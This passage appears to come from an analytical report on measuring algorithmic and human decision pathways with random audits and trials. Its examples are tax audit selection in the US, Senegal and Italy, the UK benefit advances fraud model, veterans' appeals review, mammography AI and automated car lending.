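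Nearly all the uncertainty in this estimate comes from the ten wage earners, because each represents 900 returns. Moving 500 audits from business owners to wage earners would cut the margin of error from about 5,800 to 5,200. The office might still prefer the equal split if it mainly wants to study business owners, or if it cares more about lost tax than the number of errors.

### Audits are an imperfect measure of the truth

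The arithmetic above assumes that audit findings are correct, but an auditor may never discover income that a builder received in cash. If auditors miss the same share of errors in selected and random audits, the estimated number of errors is too low, but selection's share of them doesn't change. But auditors may well miss a larger share in random audits. The experiments with search tasks and mammograms suggest that people overlook more targets when targets are rare, and an auditor who opens a random return has little reason to expect errors. If auditors found 90% of the errors in selected returns and 60% in random ones, there would be about 6,700 errors in the selected returns and 33,000 in the others. Selection would then have picked out 17% of the returns with errors instead of 23%.

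Auditors sometimes find errors in correct returns, which matters a great deal in random audits. If they wrongly faulted 1% of correct returns, about 20 of the 40 errors found in the random sample would be false, and the estimate of missed errors would fall by half. The same rate would hardly affect the count from the selected returns, because only about 4,000 of those are correct.

An office that audits by letter will also count some correct returns as wrong if it treats silence as proof of an error. In 2018, about 40% of people who received an audit letter from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) answered neither it nor the formal notice that followed, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, a watchdog inside the agency. One remedy is for a second auditor to repeat a sample of the random audits without knowing the first result.

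### The National Research Program

The IRS's National Research Program conducts the best-known random audits. The IRS sorts individual returns into groups by income and type of return, then draws at random within each group, with higher rates for high earners and people with business income. The first round covered about 45,000 returns for the 2001 tax year. Starting with the 2006 tax year, the IRS switched to annual samples of roughly 14,000, which analysts could pool over several years.

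These audits are thorough, but the examiners don't check every line. Before anyone contacts the taxpayer, IRS staff collect earlier returns and reports from employers and banks. An experienced examiner uses this file to decide which items need checking, and how. Some returns need no contact with the taxpayer, some need only a letter, and the rest need an interview. Because examiners still miss some income, the IRS adjusts the audit results upwards when it estimates unpaid tax.

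The IRS also uses random audit results to train the formulas that select returns for ordinary audits. Analysts look for combinations of entries that distinguish returns with large errors, then use them to score newly filed returns. A person screens high-scoring returns before the IRS opens an audit. Ordinary audits alone would make poor training data because they cover only returns that someone already suspected. A formula trained on them could learn which suspicious returns have the worst errors, but it couldn't learn to find errors in returns that look innocent.

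Random audits can also test a new formula if analysts keep some of them out of the training data. In the invented example, each random audit represents 495 returns. If a new algorithm would have selected 4 of the 40 bad returns in the random sample, it would have caught about 1,980 errors that the old one missed. An estimate based on only four returns is very imprecise, so the test needs a large sample or several years of data.

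### Inspectors and a risk score in Senegal

A tax office can compare two ways of selecting audits by using each for part of its audit programme. Senegal's tax administration began doing this in 2018. In *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) describe how inspectors chose about half of the firms to audit, while the administration used a risk score to select most of the others. People carried out every audit, so the experiment varied only how firms were selected.

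The risk score is a formula that doesn't use machine learning. It combines four signs of inconsistency, such as declared sales below what customs records imply, and six signs of unusual behaviour, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. The researchers chose the weights by judgement and added up the results over four years of tax declarations. They wanted a score that inspectors could understand and had too few digital records of past audits to do much machine learning.

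Inspectors proposed their cases first, without knowing the algorithm's choices. The researchers then took the same number of firms from the top of the risk ranking in each tax centre, and a committee removed some firms, mainly those with a recent audit. Only 16 of the 317 full audits planned for the first year were on both lists, according to the trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018). By the algorithm's measure, the inspectors' choices for desk audits were only slightly riskier than random ones, with an average risk score of 33, compared with 25 for random firms and 95 for the algorithm's choices, according to early figures in Bachas's *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*.

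Chance played a smaller part than the word "experiment" suggests.

| | Full audits | Desk audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who does them | A team, at the firm's premises | One inspector, at the tax office |
| How firms got onto the list | Inspectors' choice or highest risk scores | The same two methods, plus some firms at random |
| Order of work | The tax office decided, with a randomly alternating order as a suggestion | Random, but inspectors could ignore it |
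| Extra information about the firm | Three main risk flags for the algorithm's cases | Random: nothing, the flags, or the flags and the firm's data |

Desk audits that came from the algorithm or the random draw were also randomly assigned to inspectors within each office. But firms were not randomly assigned to the inspectors' list or the algorithm's list. The comparison of the two lists is still valid, because it is meant to show what audits find among each method's top choices. The results apply only to those choices, however. Filling the whole programme with either method alone would have required auditing firms that the method rated as less promising.

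### Why inspectors skipped many of the algorithm's cases

Inspectors knew which cases they hadn't chosen, because their spreadsheets labelled both the algorithm's cases and the random ones "New methods". In desk audits, they couldn't tell from the label whether a case was the algorithm's or random. Full audits included no random cases, so the label identified the algorithm's cases.

According to the counts in the 2022 draft, inspectors started 57% of the full audits on their own list and 44% of those on the algorithm's. For desk audits in 2018 and 2019, they started 50% of their own choices, 32% of the algorithm's and 33% of the random ones. These figures come from partial data, and another tabulation in the draft shows higher rates for 2019. Inspectors could also audit firms on neither list, and these unplanned cases made up 47% of the full audits they started and 73% of the desk audits.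 As a result, the algorithm chose far less than half of the audits that took place, although it had chosen half of the programme.

Several things made the algorithm's cases easy to skip. The head of the tax administration had signed a guideline telling staff to follow the assigned order, but nobody could enforce it, so inspectors could do their own cases first and run out of time for the others. The experiment didn't change their pay or career incentives. They also preferred large firms, and the firms they selected had average sales about 60% higher than the algorithm's. Size doesn't fully explain why they skipped the algorithm's cases, because they started fewer of them at almost every size of firm. In a 2024 summary of the study, Brockmeyer likewise reported that recorded characteristics couldn't account for the difference.

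The similar rates for algorithm-selected and random desk audits suggest that inspectors were reluctant to work on cases somebody else had chosen, but inspectors may also have seen little more promise in the algorithm's cases than in random ones. The audits that did start give some support to the second explanation. Algorithm-selected desk audits ended in a demand for more tax about 8 percentage points less often than those the inspectors chose, and random ones about 15 points less often. The 7-point difference between algorithm-selected and random audits could easily be due to chance.

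### What skipped audits do to the comparison

An intention-to-treat analysis includes every selected firm and counts an audit that never happened as zero. It estimates what the ministry would gain by handing inspectors an algorithm's list and changing nothing else, but it can't separate bad selection from skipped work. Suppose inspectors carry out 60% of their own cases and 43% of the algorithm's, and uncover the same amount per audit. The algorithm's list will yield 28% less per selected firm, because $43/60\approx0.72$.

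Looking only at completed audits doesn't solve the problem. The algorithm would look better than it is if inspectors started its most promising cases, and worse if they put less effort into cases they hadn't chosen. Both may have happened, and the design gives no way to tell which effect was larger. A future trial could reduce the problem by giving inspectors a single list that doesn't show whether an inspector or the algorithm selected each firm, though inspectors would recognize their own proposals. Alternatively, a central unit could choose the human-selected half of the cases, so that no inspector audited a firm they had picked themselves.

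Skipping is even worse for the random audits, because their value depends on examining the firms selected at random. Inspectors started 119 of the 364 random audits in the 2022 counts. If they had found underpaid tax in 40% of those (an invented figure), the share of all 364 firms that underpaid could be from 13% to 80%, depending on how many of the other 245 had underpaid.

The experiment's test of extra information is easier to interpret, because desk audits were randomly assigned to come with risk flags or data. Inspectors were 3.5 percentage points more likely to start a case that came with extra information, but they were no better at finding evasion in it. The information therefore seems to have saved them effort without improving the audits.

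### From 89% to 47% less evasion

The reported result changed substantially between 2022 and 2025. In 2022, Bachas and colleagues found no significant difference between the two lists in the amount of tax that inspectors demanded. That comparison excluded audits that inspectors never started and audits that produced no demand. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, a World Bank working paper published in September 2025, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues reported that the algorithm's audits were 18 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 89% less evasion.

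The listing for the same working paper now has a different abstract, in which Bachas and colleagues give 17 points and 47%. The latest version, the replication archive from January 2026, has the same figures (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*). A copy in another working-paper series still has the old figures. IGC, a research centre that works on growth in developing countries, also uses the 18 points and specifies that they refer to full audits.

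This is a large revision. For every 100 francs of evasion found through the inspectors' list, the paper now reports 53 found through the algorithm's list, instead of 11. Neither the new abstract nor the archive's description gives a reason. Two World Bank reviewers, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, ran the code on the confidential data and reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper. Their report covers the third submission of the material and doesn't mention the change. The figures changed between September and January, when the team was preparing its code for this check, so it's a fair guess that somebody found a mistake, but outsiders can't test that guess without access to the tax records. The figures to cite are 17 points and 47%, the second with some caution.

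It is also unclear from the abstract whether skipped audits count as zeros in the 47% figure. If they do, and inspectors carried out 43% of the algorithm's list and 60% of the other, as in the example above, the algorithm's completed audits would have uncovered about 26% less on average than those from the other list. Skipped audits would then explain about as much of the shortfall as poor selection.

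Bachas and colleagues attribute the result to inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. They also calculate that a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. The earlier draft supports the point about data. Only about 28% of taxpayers appeared in records from customs, the treasury or trading partners. In full audits of firms with such records, the algorithm's cases led to a demand for more tax about 10 percentage points more often than the inspectors' cases, but for firms without them, the algorithm's cases did so 11 points less often. The suppliers who adjusted credit limits also did best where the model had little information about a customer.

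By contrast, *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) reports a property tax experiment, also in Senegal, in the capital, where algorithms valued buildings more accurately than officials did, judged against professional assessors' valuations. A building's size and location are probably easier to record in a database than the signs that make an inspector suspicious of a firm.

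### An Italian estimate without random audits

Evidence from Italy is much more favourable to algorithms. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, use the tax returns and audits of all Italian sole proprietors. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with the same number chosen by machine learning would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%, and the amount taxpayers pay back by 29%.

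No tax office made these replacements. The records contain what inspectors found in the audits that the algorithm would drop, but researchers have to predict the results of the audits it would add, using audits of other people whom inspectors chose. Suppose two shopkeepers file identical returns, and an inspector audits the one with a new sports car parked outside. An algorithm that learns from this audit will expect the other shopkeeper to be hiding just as much. Battaglini and colleagues designed their method to deal with this kind of selection. Without random audits, though, any such method has to rely on assumptions about how audited and unaudited taxpayers differ, and the tax returns alone can't confirm those assumptions.

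The estimate is large enough to need checking. If 100 audits uncover 100 units of evasion and replacing 10 of them raises the total to 138, the 10 new audits must uncover 38 units even if the ones they replaced had uncovered none. That is 3.8 times the original average per audit. The estimate could be right, because a few taxpayers often account for much of the evasion, but it depends on the algorithm's predictions being accurate for people whom inspectors had not chosen to audit.

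The Italian and Senegalese results don't directly contradict each other. The Italian calculation replaces only the weakest 10% of the inspectors' choices, while in Senegal a simple score selected half of the programme. A model can be good at finding the weakest tenth of the inspectors' choices and still be worse than inspectors at choosing all the cases. Inspectors in Senegal could also leave the algorithm's cases until the end of the year, which can't happen in the Italian calculation.

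Italy's tax authority could test the estimate at modest cost. It could identify the least promising tenth of next year's planned audits and replace a randomly chosen half of them with audits the algorithm selects. Comparing the two halves would show how much more evasion the algorithm finds. Counting replacement audits that inspectors did not carry out as finding no evasion would include the effect of the reluctance seen in Senegal.

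## Random checks of benefit decisions

Benefit agencies also check random cases. Checking them after the decision shows how often decisions are wrong. But to measure what human review changes, an agency has to choose cases at random before the decision, send those to a reviewer and let the others go ahead without one.

A later audit can find errors, but it can't show how many of them a reviewer would have caught. An auditor may spend a day on a case and phone the claimant's employer, while a reviewer has ten minutes and only the file to work from.

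### Random checks after payment

The US Department of Labor's Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme requires states to draw random samples of unemployment insurance decisions every week. Most states check at least 480 payments a year, and the ten smallest check 360. If 15% of a state's payments contained an error, 480 checks would estimate that rate with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. States also sample denied claims, so the programme can find wrongful denials as well as overpayments.

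Investigators gather the facts of each case again instead of just rereading the file. They contact the claimant and employers, and check past wages, why the job ended, any earnings in the week of the payment, and the claimant's search for work.

Many weekly payments go out without anyone examining them, because nothing in the claimant's answers causes the software to stop them. The random sample includes these payments, so it can find errors that routine processing misses, such as payments to people who keep claiming after they return to work. But the error rate covers all payments, whether or not a person examined them. A state could record which sampled payments a person had examined, but comparing them with the others would have the same problem as using logs, since staff mostly see the doubtful cases.

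The UK's Department for Work and Pensions runs a similar programme, described in *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The department samples five or six benefits a year and carries forward earlier error rates for others. In 2025–26, it estimated that 8.5% of spending on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, was overpaid, down from 9.7% the year before.

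Most of these errors would be hard for a reviewer to prevent. Excluding the state pension, overpayments came to 6.0% of spending, of which fraud made up 4.2 points, claimants' mistakes 1.1 and official error 0.6. A reviewer who sees only what the claimant declared can't detect an undeclared second job or a change that happens after the decision. Overpayments of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, mainly because more claimants failed to report that their condition had improved or that they needed less help.

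Official error is a better guide to what review might prevent, but agencies can disagree about which errors count as official. The department overpaid £62 million because it did not account for income from other benefits. It counts some of these cases as claimants' errors, although its own records showed the income. The National Audit Office thinks they are official errors, and a reviewer with access to those records could presumably have caught them.

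The department also re-examines existing Universal Credit claims through its Targeted Case Review programme. It uses rules to select most cases, and picks some at random to check that no new types of error are appearing. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department is testing a machine-learning model to help select cases, and that 21% of reviews find a payment error, according to a research group. We can't tell from that figure whether the selection works without also knowing the error rate among the randomly picked cases.

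### The Universal Credit advances model

New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment. Since May 2022, a machine-learning model has scored these requests for risk of fraud. If a request scores above a threshold, the department pauses the payment until a caseworker approves or refuses the request. Most other requests are approved automatically, though another fraud control can stop them. This is selective referral, with no automated refusals.

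*Universal Credit Advances Model* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2025), a fairness assessment of the model covering April 2024 to March 2025, reports that the model was 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraud as a random sample, meaning that caseworkers refused flagged requests 2.9 times as often as requests in the sample. The Department (2026) has since sent Parliament a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness in a letter dated 10 July, which anyone using the 2.9 figure should also check.

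The 2.9 is harder to interpret than it looks. The department says it built the sample by combining random low-risk and random high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half of the sample was high-risk and the analysts didn't weight the results, the ratio couldn't have exceeded 2. With a refusal rate of $h$ for high-risk requests and $l$ for low-risk ones, it would be

$$\frac{h}{(h+l)/2}=\frac{2h}{h+l}\le 2$$

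The department may instead have drawn the same percentage of each group, or weighted the results to represent all requests. In that case, 2.9 is the ratio of the refusal rate among flagged requests to the rate among all requests. If the model flags a share $s$ of requests, the flagged ones contain a fraction $2.9s$ of the fraud that caseworkers would find by checking every request. That is 14.5% if the model flags 5% of requests, and 58% if it flags 20%. The department withholds how widely it uses the model, and the assessment gives the ratio but not the two refusal rates.

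The savings are small. According to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025), the department estimates that the model saved £4.4 million over three years, but it has no estimate of the model's cost because it can't separate this from its other data analytics spending. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's top official, reports that caseworkers refused about 7,000 flagged requests in those years.

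The department estimates that fraud and error on advances cost between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, out of £0.8 billion paid. The model saves roughly £1.5 million a year, which could be anywhere from about 2% to nearly all of what would otherwise be lost. Schofield explains that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure advances fraud and infers the level from its wider statistics. This is a little surprising, because the department already sends randomly chosen low-risk requests to caseworkers, partly to monitor the fraud that the model misses. That sample may be too small to give a useful estimate.

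### Does the caseworker know why a request was sent?

The department counts a flagged request as fraudulent if the caseworker refuses it. A caseworker who knew that the model had flagged a request might look harder for problems, or refuse a genuine claimant whose evidence was incomplete, and either would raise the model's hit rate.

Suppose the model is useless, so that 1,000 flagged requests and 1,000 random ones each contain 20 frauds. Caseworkers who know which requests the model flagged might produce these results:

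| | Frauds refused | Genuine requests refused | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 40 | 58 |
| Random | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The model would seem to be 2.9 times as effective as chance, matching the published figure, even though it could not find fraud. The hit rate could also sustain itself, because review results go back into the model's training data, and the model could learn to flag the genuine requests that caseworkers tend to refuse.

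The department tries to prevent this by blinding caseworkers. According to its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, they receive a mix of high-risk and control requests with no risk rating, and aren't told when a referral came from the model. This blinding makes the 2.9 figure much more credible.

Even with blinding, a caseworker who handles many referrals may notice what sort of request the model tends to flag. She also knows that each request was referred for checking, which may make her more suspicious of all of them, including those chosen at random. Blinding also doesn't make her decisions correct. If people are refused because they can't produce a document in time, they count as successes for the model whether or not they were honest.

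### Who gets flagged

The fairness assessment compares how often the model flagged requests from different groups of claimants and how often caseworkers refused the flagged requests. The department considers it a good sign if a group's rates are both higher or both lower than the comparison group's.

| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of being flagged | Relative chance that a flagged request is refused | Department's view |
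|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| People reporting an illness | Others | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

The National Audit Office points to older claimants and non-UK nationals. When the model flags a genuine request, the department will eventually pay it, but the claimant first has to find and provide more evidence. Groups that the model flags too often bear more of that burden. The median delay for flagged requests that caseworkers approved was one day. The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and decided to keep using the model but retrain it.

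The department's test is poor. The department accepts the results for couples because both numbers are below 1. But caseworkers refused flagged requests from couples only about a quarter as often as those from single people, so they had to check about four times as many for each refusal. By that measure, the model does worse for couples than for people aged 55 to 65, whose results the department considers a problem.

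The result for non-UK nationals is ambiguous. Caseworkers refused their flagged requests about as often as those of UK nationals. We'd expect this if more of the requests from non-UK nationals were fraudulent and the model had detected this, but also if caseworkers wrongly refused more non-UK nationals. (Fraudsters also lie about who they are, so some of these claimants may be UK nationals.) Full random audits in each group, by staff who didn't know the caseworker's decision, could distinguish these explanations. They would also show how much fraud the model misses in each group.

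The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry after the department assured it that nationality isn't a risk factor in the model (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). Even without nationality as a risk factor, a model can flag one nationality more often by using other information correlated with it.

### A random second look at veterans' appeals

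The US Board of Veterans' Appeals provides a rare example of random review before a decision takes effect. The Board decides appeals from veterans over disability and other benefits. For nearly 15 years, it randomly selected 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct the decision before it went out.

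Ho, Handan-Nader, Ames and Marcus (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used this as a natural experiment. Using data on nearly 600,000 cases, they compared cases randomly selected for attorney review with those that weren't. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the court above the Board, or on how often the court overturned decisions or sent them back.

The sample was large enough for this to be informative. If about 36,000 of the cases had a review, and the court normally sent back 5% (an invented figure) of all the Board's decisions, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.2 percentage points.

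Ho and colleagues attribute the failure to the programme's other purpose, which was to measure the Board's own accuracy. Each error the attorneys reported made the Board look less accurate, so they had a reason to let doubtful decisions pass. An agency that reviews an algorithm's decisions could easily make the same mistake, for instance by judging the review team on how accurate the algorithm appears.

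Other parts of the result are less likely to carry over, because people wrote the drafts. A judge had already considered each case, so the attorneys were looking for what an experienced person had missed. A reviewer of automated decisions would be the first person to look, and might find more. The Board's judges also knew that any draft might be selected for review, which could have made them more careful with all of them. Automated decisions wouldn't improve in this way. The experiment can't measure this benefit, because it would improve the drafts in both groups equally.

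An algorithm may also be making the same error in thousands of cases at once, and engineers can correct them all, while a judge who receives a memo about an error may avoid it in her next few hundred cases. Much of the value of reviewing an algorithm could therefore come from finding repeated errors. A comparison of reviewed and unreviewed cases would not measure that value if the correction reached both groups.

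### Turning the advances sample into a trial

The department's random sample of low-risk advances is close to being a trial of human review. It randomly selects some of these requests for a caseworker to review, apparently before payment, while most of the others are processed automatically. But the department uses the sample to test the model, and hasn't reported what happened to the two groups. To measure the effect of review, it would have to compare the groups' wrongful payments, wrongful refusals and delays by intention to treat, because other fraud controls also send some requests outside the sample to caseworkers.

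If 1% of automatic payments are wrong and review halves this without introducing any errors, the department would need about 4,700 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Someone would also have to establish the right answer for each request. Contractors' work on Targeted Case Review cost about £270 per case. At that price, checking all 9,400 requests would cost about £2.5 million, more than half of what the model saved in three years.

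Even then, the trial would apply only to low-risk requests. Caseworkers review all the high-risk ones, so nobody can observe what would happen without that review. The department could find out by paying a small random share of flagged requests automatically and auditing them afterwards. The average advance is about £570, so this might be affordable. But ministers may not want to explain why they paid requests that their model had flagged as fraud.

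## Applying a trial's result to another site

Even a well-run trial in one office may not show what human review would do in another. Most organizations will never run a trial of their own, so they have to judge whether a published result holds for them. Four things need to be alike:

- The mix of cases. Review usually prevents more errors among hard cases, so an office with more of them should gain more.
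- The algorithm. Its version and the threshold at which it flags a case affect how many errors are left for reviewers to catch.
- The reviewers. Their skill and the time they have for each case affect how many of those errors they catch.
- The pathway that the new one replaces. Adding a reviewer helps less if somebody already checks the cases.

Arithmetic can correct for the first difference, but usually not for the others.

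### Reweighting for a different mix of cases

If a trial reports its effect separately for each type of case, another site can combine those effects using its own mix:

$$\text{effect at the new site}=\sum_g(\text{trial's effect for type }g)\times(\text{share of type }g\text{ at the new site})$$

Suppose review prevents 2 errors per 1,000 simple cases and 12 per 1,000 complex ones. In a trial where 80% of cases are simple, review would prevent 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.0 errors per 1,000 cases overall. At a site where half are simple, it would prevent 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 7.0 per 1,000.

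The reweighted estimate is less certain than the trial's own estimate because it relies more on complex cases, of which the trial had few. Suppose each arm had 100,000 cases, and the algorithm alone made errors in 10 per 1,000 simple cases and 60 per 1,000 complex ones. The margin of error would then be about 1.2 per 1,000 for the trial's own estimate and about 2.3 per 1,000 for the reweighted one.

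### What the calculation assumes

Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, list five conditions for carrying an effect to new people. Random assignment takes care of two of them: within each type, the trial's arms are alike, and every case could have landed in either. The other three need an argument:

- Being in the trial doesn't itself change outcomes, for instance by making reviewers more careful.
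- Every type of case at the new site also appeared in the trial.
- Cases of the same type would have the same average outcomes at the new site as in the trial, under each pathway.

Dahabreh and colleagues call the last condition "strong and untestable". A weaker version is enough if the goal is only to estimate the difference between the pathways. Error rates can then differ between the two places, as long as review changes them by the same amount in both places within each type.

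A site can still look for warning signs. If it already reviews every claim, it can compare its error rates with those in the trial's review arm. *Generalizing causal inferences from individuals in randomized trials to all trial-eligible individuals* (2017) calls such estimates "best guesses" and suggests working out how much they change if the conditions fail. In the example, if review might prevent as few as 6 errors per 1,000 complex cases at the new site instead of 12, the site should expect it to prevent between 4.0 and 7.0 errors per 1,000 cases overall.

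Analysts also need to know why two places differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine applying the result of a Los Angeles trial to New York. If New Yorkers are older and age changes the effect, reweighting by age makes sense. But suppose the researchers recorded language skill as a stand-in for age, and New Yorkers are the same age but learn the language sooner. The treatment would still affect them the same way, so the original result would apply unchanged, and reweighting it by language skill would make it wrong.

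Analysts can't distinguish these two situations from the data on language skill. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore ask them to draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every part that might work differently at the new site. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for finding the right formula from such a diagram, though for some diagrams no formula exists.

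### When the reviewers or the algorithm differ

Reweighting changes the share of each case type but keeps the trial's effect for each type, which depends on that trial's algorithm and staff. Suppose the trial's reviewers caught 30% of the algorithm's errors, or 3 per 1,000 simple cases and 18 per 1,000 complex ones. If they also introduced 1 error per 1,000 simple cases and 6 per 1,000 complex ones, the net effects were 2 and 12 fewer errors per 1,000. The table shows how these effects change if a new site has a different algorithm or staff but its reviewers wrongly change the same share of correct outputs.

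| New site | Net errors prevented per 1,000 simple cases | Per 1,000 complex cases | With half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm and reviewers | 2 | 12 | 7.0 |
| Reviewers have less time and catch 20% of errors | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| A newer algorithm makes half as many errors | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

An analyst who only reweighted the published effects would predict 7.0 in every row. The site could get a better prediction by measuring how often its own algorithm makes errors, how often its reviewers catch them, and how often its reviewers introduce new ones, then calculating the effect from those rates.

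### From double reading to a single reader

The Swedish and English screening trials compare AI-supported pathways with double reading. American clinics usually have one radiologist per mammogram, so they have no second reader to drop.

Suppose one radiologist finds 4.5 cancers per 1,000 women, two find 5.0, and one with AI finds 6.0. A European trial that replaced two readers with one reader plus AI would show 1.0 extra cancer found per 1,000 women and half as many readings. An American clinic that already used one reader and added the same software would find 1.5 extra cancers per 1,000 with no reduction in readings. Reweighting the European result by age or breast density can't produce the American one, because the trial had no arm in which one radiologist read without AI.

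The more dangerous mistake is to expect the same reduction in work at another site. A clinic with one reader per image can halve its readings only by leaving half of the images unread, which MASAI didn't test.

Double reading also varies between countries. In Norway, unlike in MASAI, the two radiologists work independently. They score each breast from 1 to 5, and if either gives a score of 2 or more, the case goes to a consensus meeting.

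In PRISM, a single radiologist reads with or without AI, which is the comparison American clinics need. Most of its images will be tomosynthesis, according to UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). This matters because AITIC's software missed cancers at a higher rate in low-scoring tomosynthesis examinations than in ordinary mammograms. UCLA Radiology also notes that an earlier technology, computer-aided detection, did well in small experiments. By 2016, over 90% of American imaging centres used it, yet large studies found that it increased recalls and made diagnosis less accurate.

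### How scores change with equipment and software versions

A threshold that works on one mammography machine can fail on another. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial AI program on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The study wasn't randomized. Two radiologists had already read every image without AI, and the researchers simulated which images the program would flag by itself.

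They first used a single threshold of 23 on the program's 100-point scale, and then chose a separate threshold for each make of machine.

| Machine | Cancers found by radiologists, per 1,000 | Images flagged at the single threshold | Of those cancers, missed by the program | Images flagged at the machine's own threshold | Of those cancers, missed by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 5.3 | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 12.9% | 4 of 62 |
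| GE | 3.9 | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 17.2% | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.7 | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 8.4% | 8 of 33 |

Women screened on the Philips machines don't seem to have been at lower risk, since radiologists found about as many cancers among them. But the program scored their images about 10 points lower, after adjustment for age, breast density and other characteristics. Its score therefore has the same weakness as language skill in the New York example. An analyst who reweighted a trial by score would treat most of the Philips women as low-risk.

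Separate thresholds helped, but the program still missed about a quarter of the Philips cancers. The manufacturer told the researchers that its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the misses. The numbers of cancers are small. Blum and colleagues also chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, so the thresholds would probably do a little worse on new images.

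Software updates also move individual women across a threshold, even when the totals barely change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara, the program used in MASAI, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The share scoring 10 rose from 10.1% to 10.7%, and about 45% of interval cancers scored 10 with each version. But 23 of the 200 interval cancers moved up to a 10 and 24 moved down from it, so under MASAI's rule the update would have changed the number of readers for nearly a quarter of these women.

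For a programme that leaves scores of 1 to 7 unread, the new version looks much safer only when judged by the cancers that radiologists found. Of those 737 cancers, 32 had low scores with the old version and 10 with the new one. Among the interval cancers, the number with low scores rose from 61 to 67. The update brought the software closer to the radiologists' judgement, but these counts don't suggest that it got better at finding the cancers they had missed.

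### Why a trial in calm times can't settle the question

Economic conditions can change even at the same site. In the working paper *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) examines what happened to automated car loans during the COVID-19 pandemic.

At the lenders in this study, software screened each application first, then approved it, rejected it or sent it to a credit analyst, who decided independently. Because no lender assigned applications at random, loans approved by software and by analysts went to different sorts of borrower. But at two lenders, the share of loans approved automatically jumped at certain credit scores. At Nissan Finance it rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720, and at Volkswagen Financial Services by 20 points at 660 and 24 points at 700. Borrowers just above and below a cutoff are otherwise much alike, so a jump in defaults there is probably due to automation.

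Crossing a cutoff changes the pathway for only some borrowers. Khoei adjusts for this in much the same way that analysts correct for non-compliance, by scaling up the difference in defaults according to the difference in automation. Finally, Khoei compares the results from before and after the pandemic began.

Before the pandemic, defaults did not differ detectably between automated loans and those that analysts approved. Afterwards, defaults within 24 months rose by 9.1 percentage points more on the automated loans (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 17). This can't be true of automated loans in general, because only 1.4% of all the loans near the cutoffs defaulted within 24 months. The estimate applies only to loans whose pathway depended on the cutoff. These were fewer than one in ten loans in the main analysis, so the estimate magnifies small chance differences.

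A second comparison gives more believable numbers. At lenders that relied almost entirely on automation, defaults within 24 months rose 1.9 points more than at lenders that also used analysts. But the heavily automated lenders had safer customers to begin with. Relief payments may have prevented more defaults among the other lenders' riskier customers, which would make automation look worse. Khoei compares borrowers with similar incomes and credit scores, which should remove some of this bias.

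Khoei attributes the gap in defaults to analysts tightening their lending while automated lending continued as before. Near the cutoffs, automated loans did become larger relative to the car's value than loans approved by analysts. Analysts may have lent less because they expected layoffs or distrusted credit scores inflated by relief programmes, but the data can't show the reason. The gap later narrowed, perhaps because lenders updated their models.

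These findings are provisional. The July draft, *When Models Fail* (2025), reported that automation did better than people near the cutoffs in calm times and that loan terms did not change afterwards. The September draft reports no difference between automation and people in calm times, and it reports that loan terms did change.

The general problem doesn't depend on these estimates. If a share $q$ of years bring a shock, the long-run effect of a pathway is

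$$(1-q)\times\text{effect in calm years}+q\times\text{effect in shock years}$$

Suppose dropping human review prevents 2 defaults per 1,000 loans in a calm year but causes 20 in a shock year. Dropping it would then increase defaults overall if shocks came more often than about one year in eleven. A trial run only in calm years would measure the 2 prevented defaults, but not the 20 additional defaults or the frequency of shocks. Reweighting the trial's cases can't fix this, because none of them come from a shock year. The auto-lending experiment, in which the machine outperformed the underwriters, has the same limit.

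A lender could prepare for a shock by permanently sending a small random share of applications through human review and another through automated-only processing. When the shock came, it would already have a randomized comparison under way and some experienced underwriters on staff. Khoei notes that in 2020 fully automated lenders had no underwriters, and other lenders couldn't quickly expand their teams.

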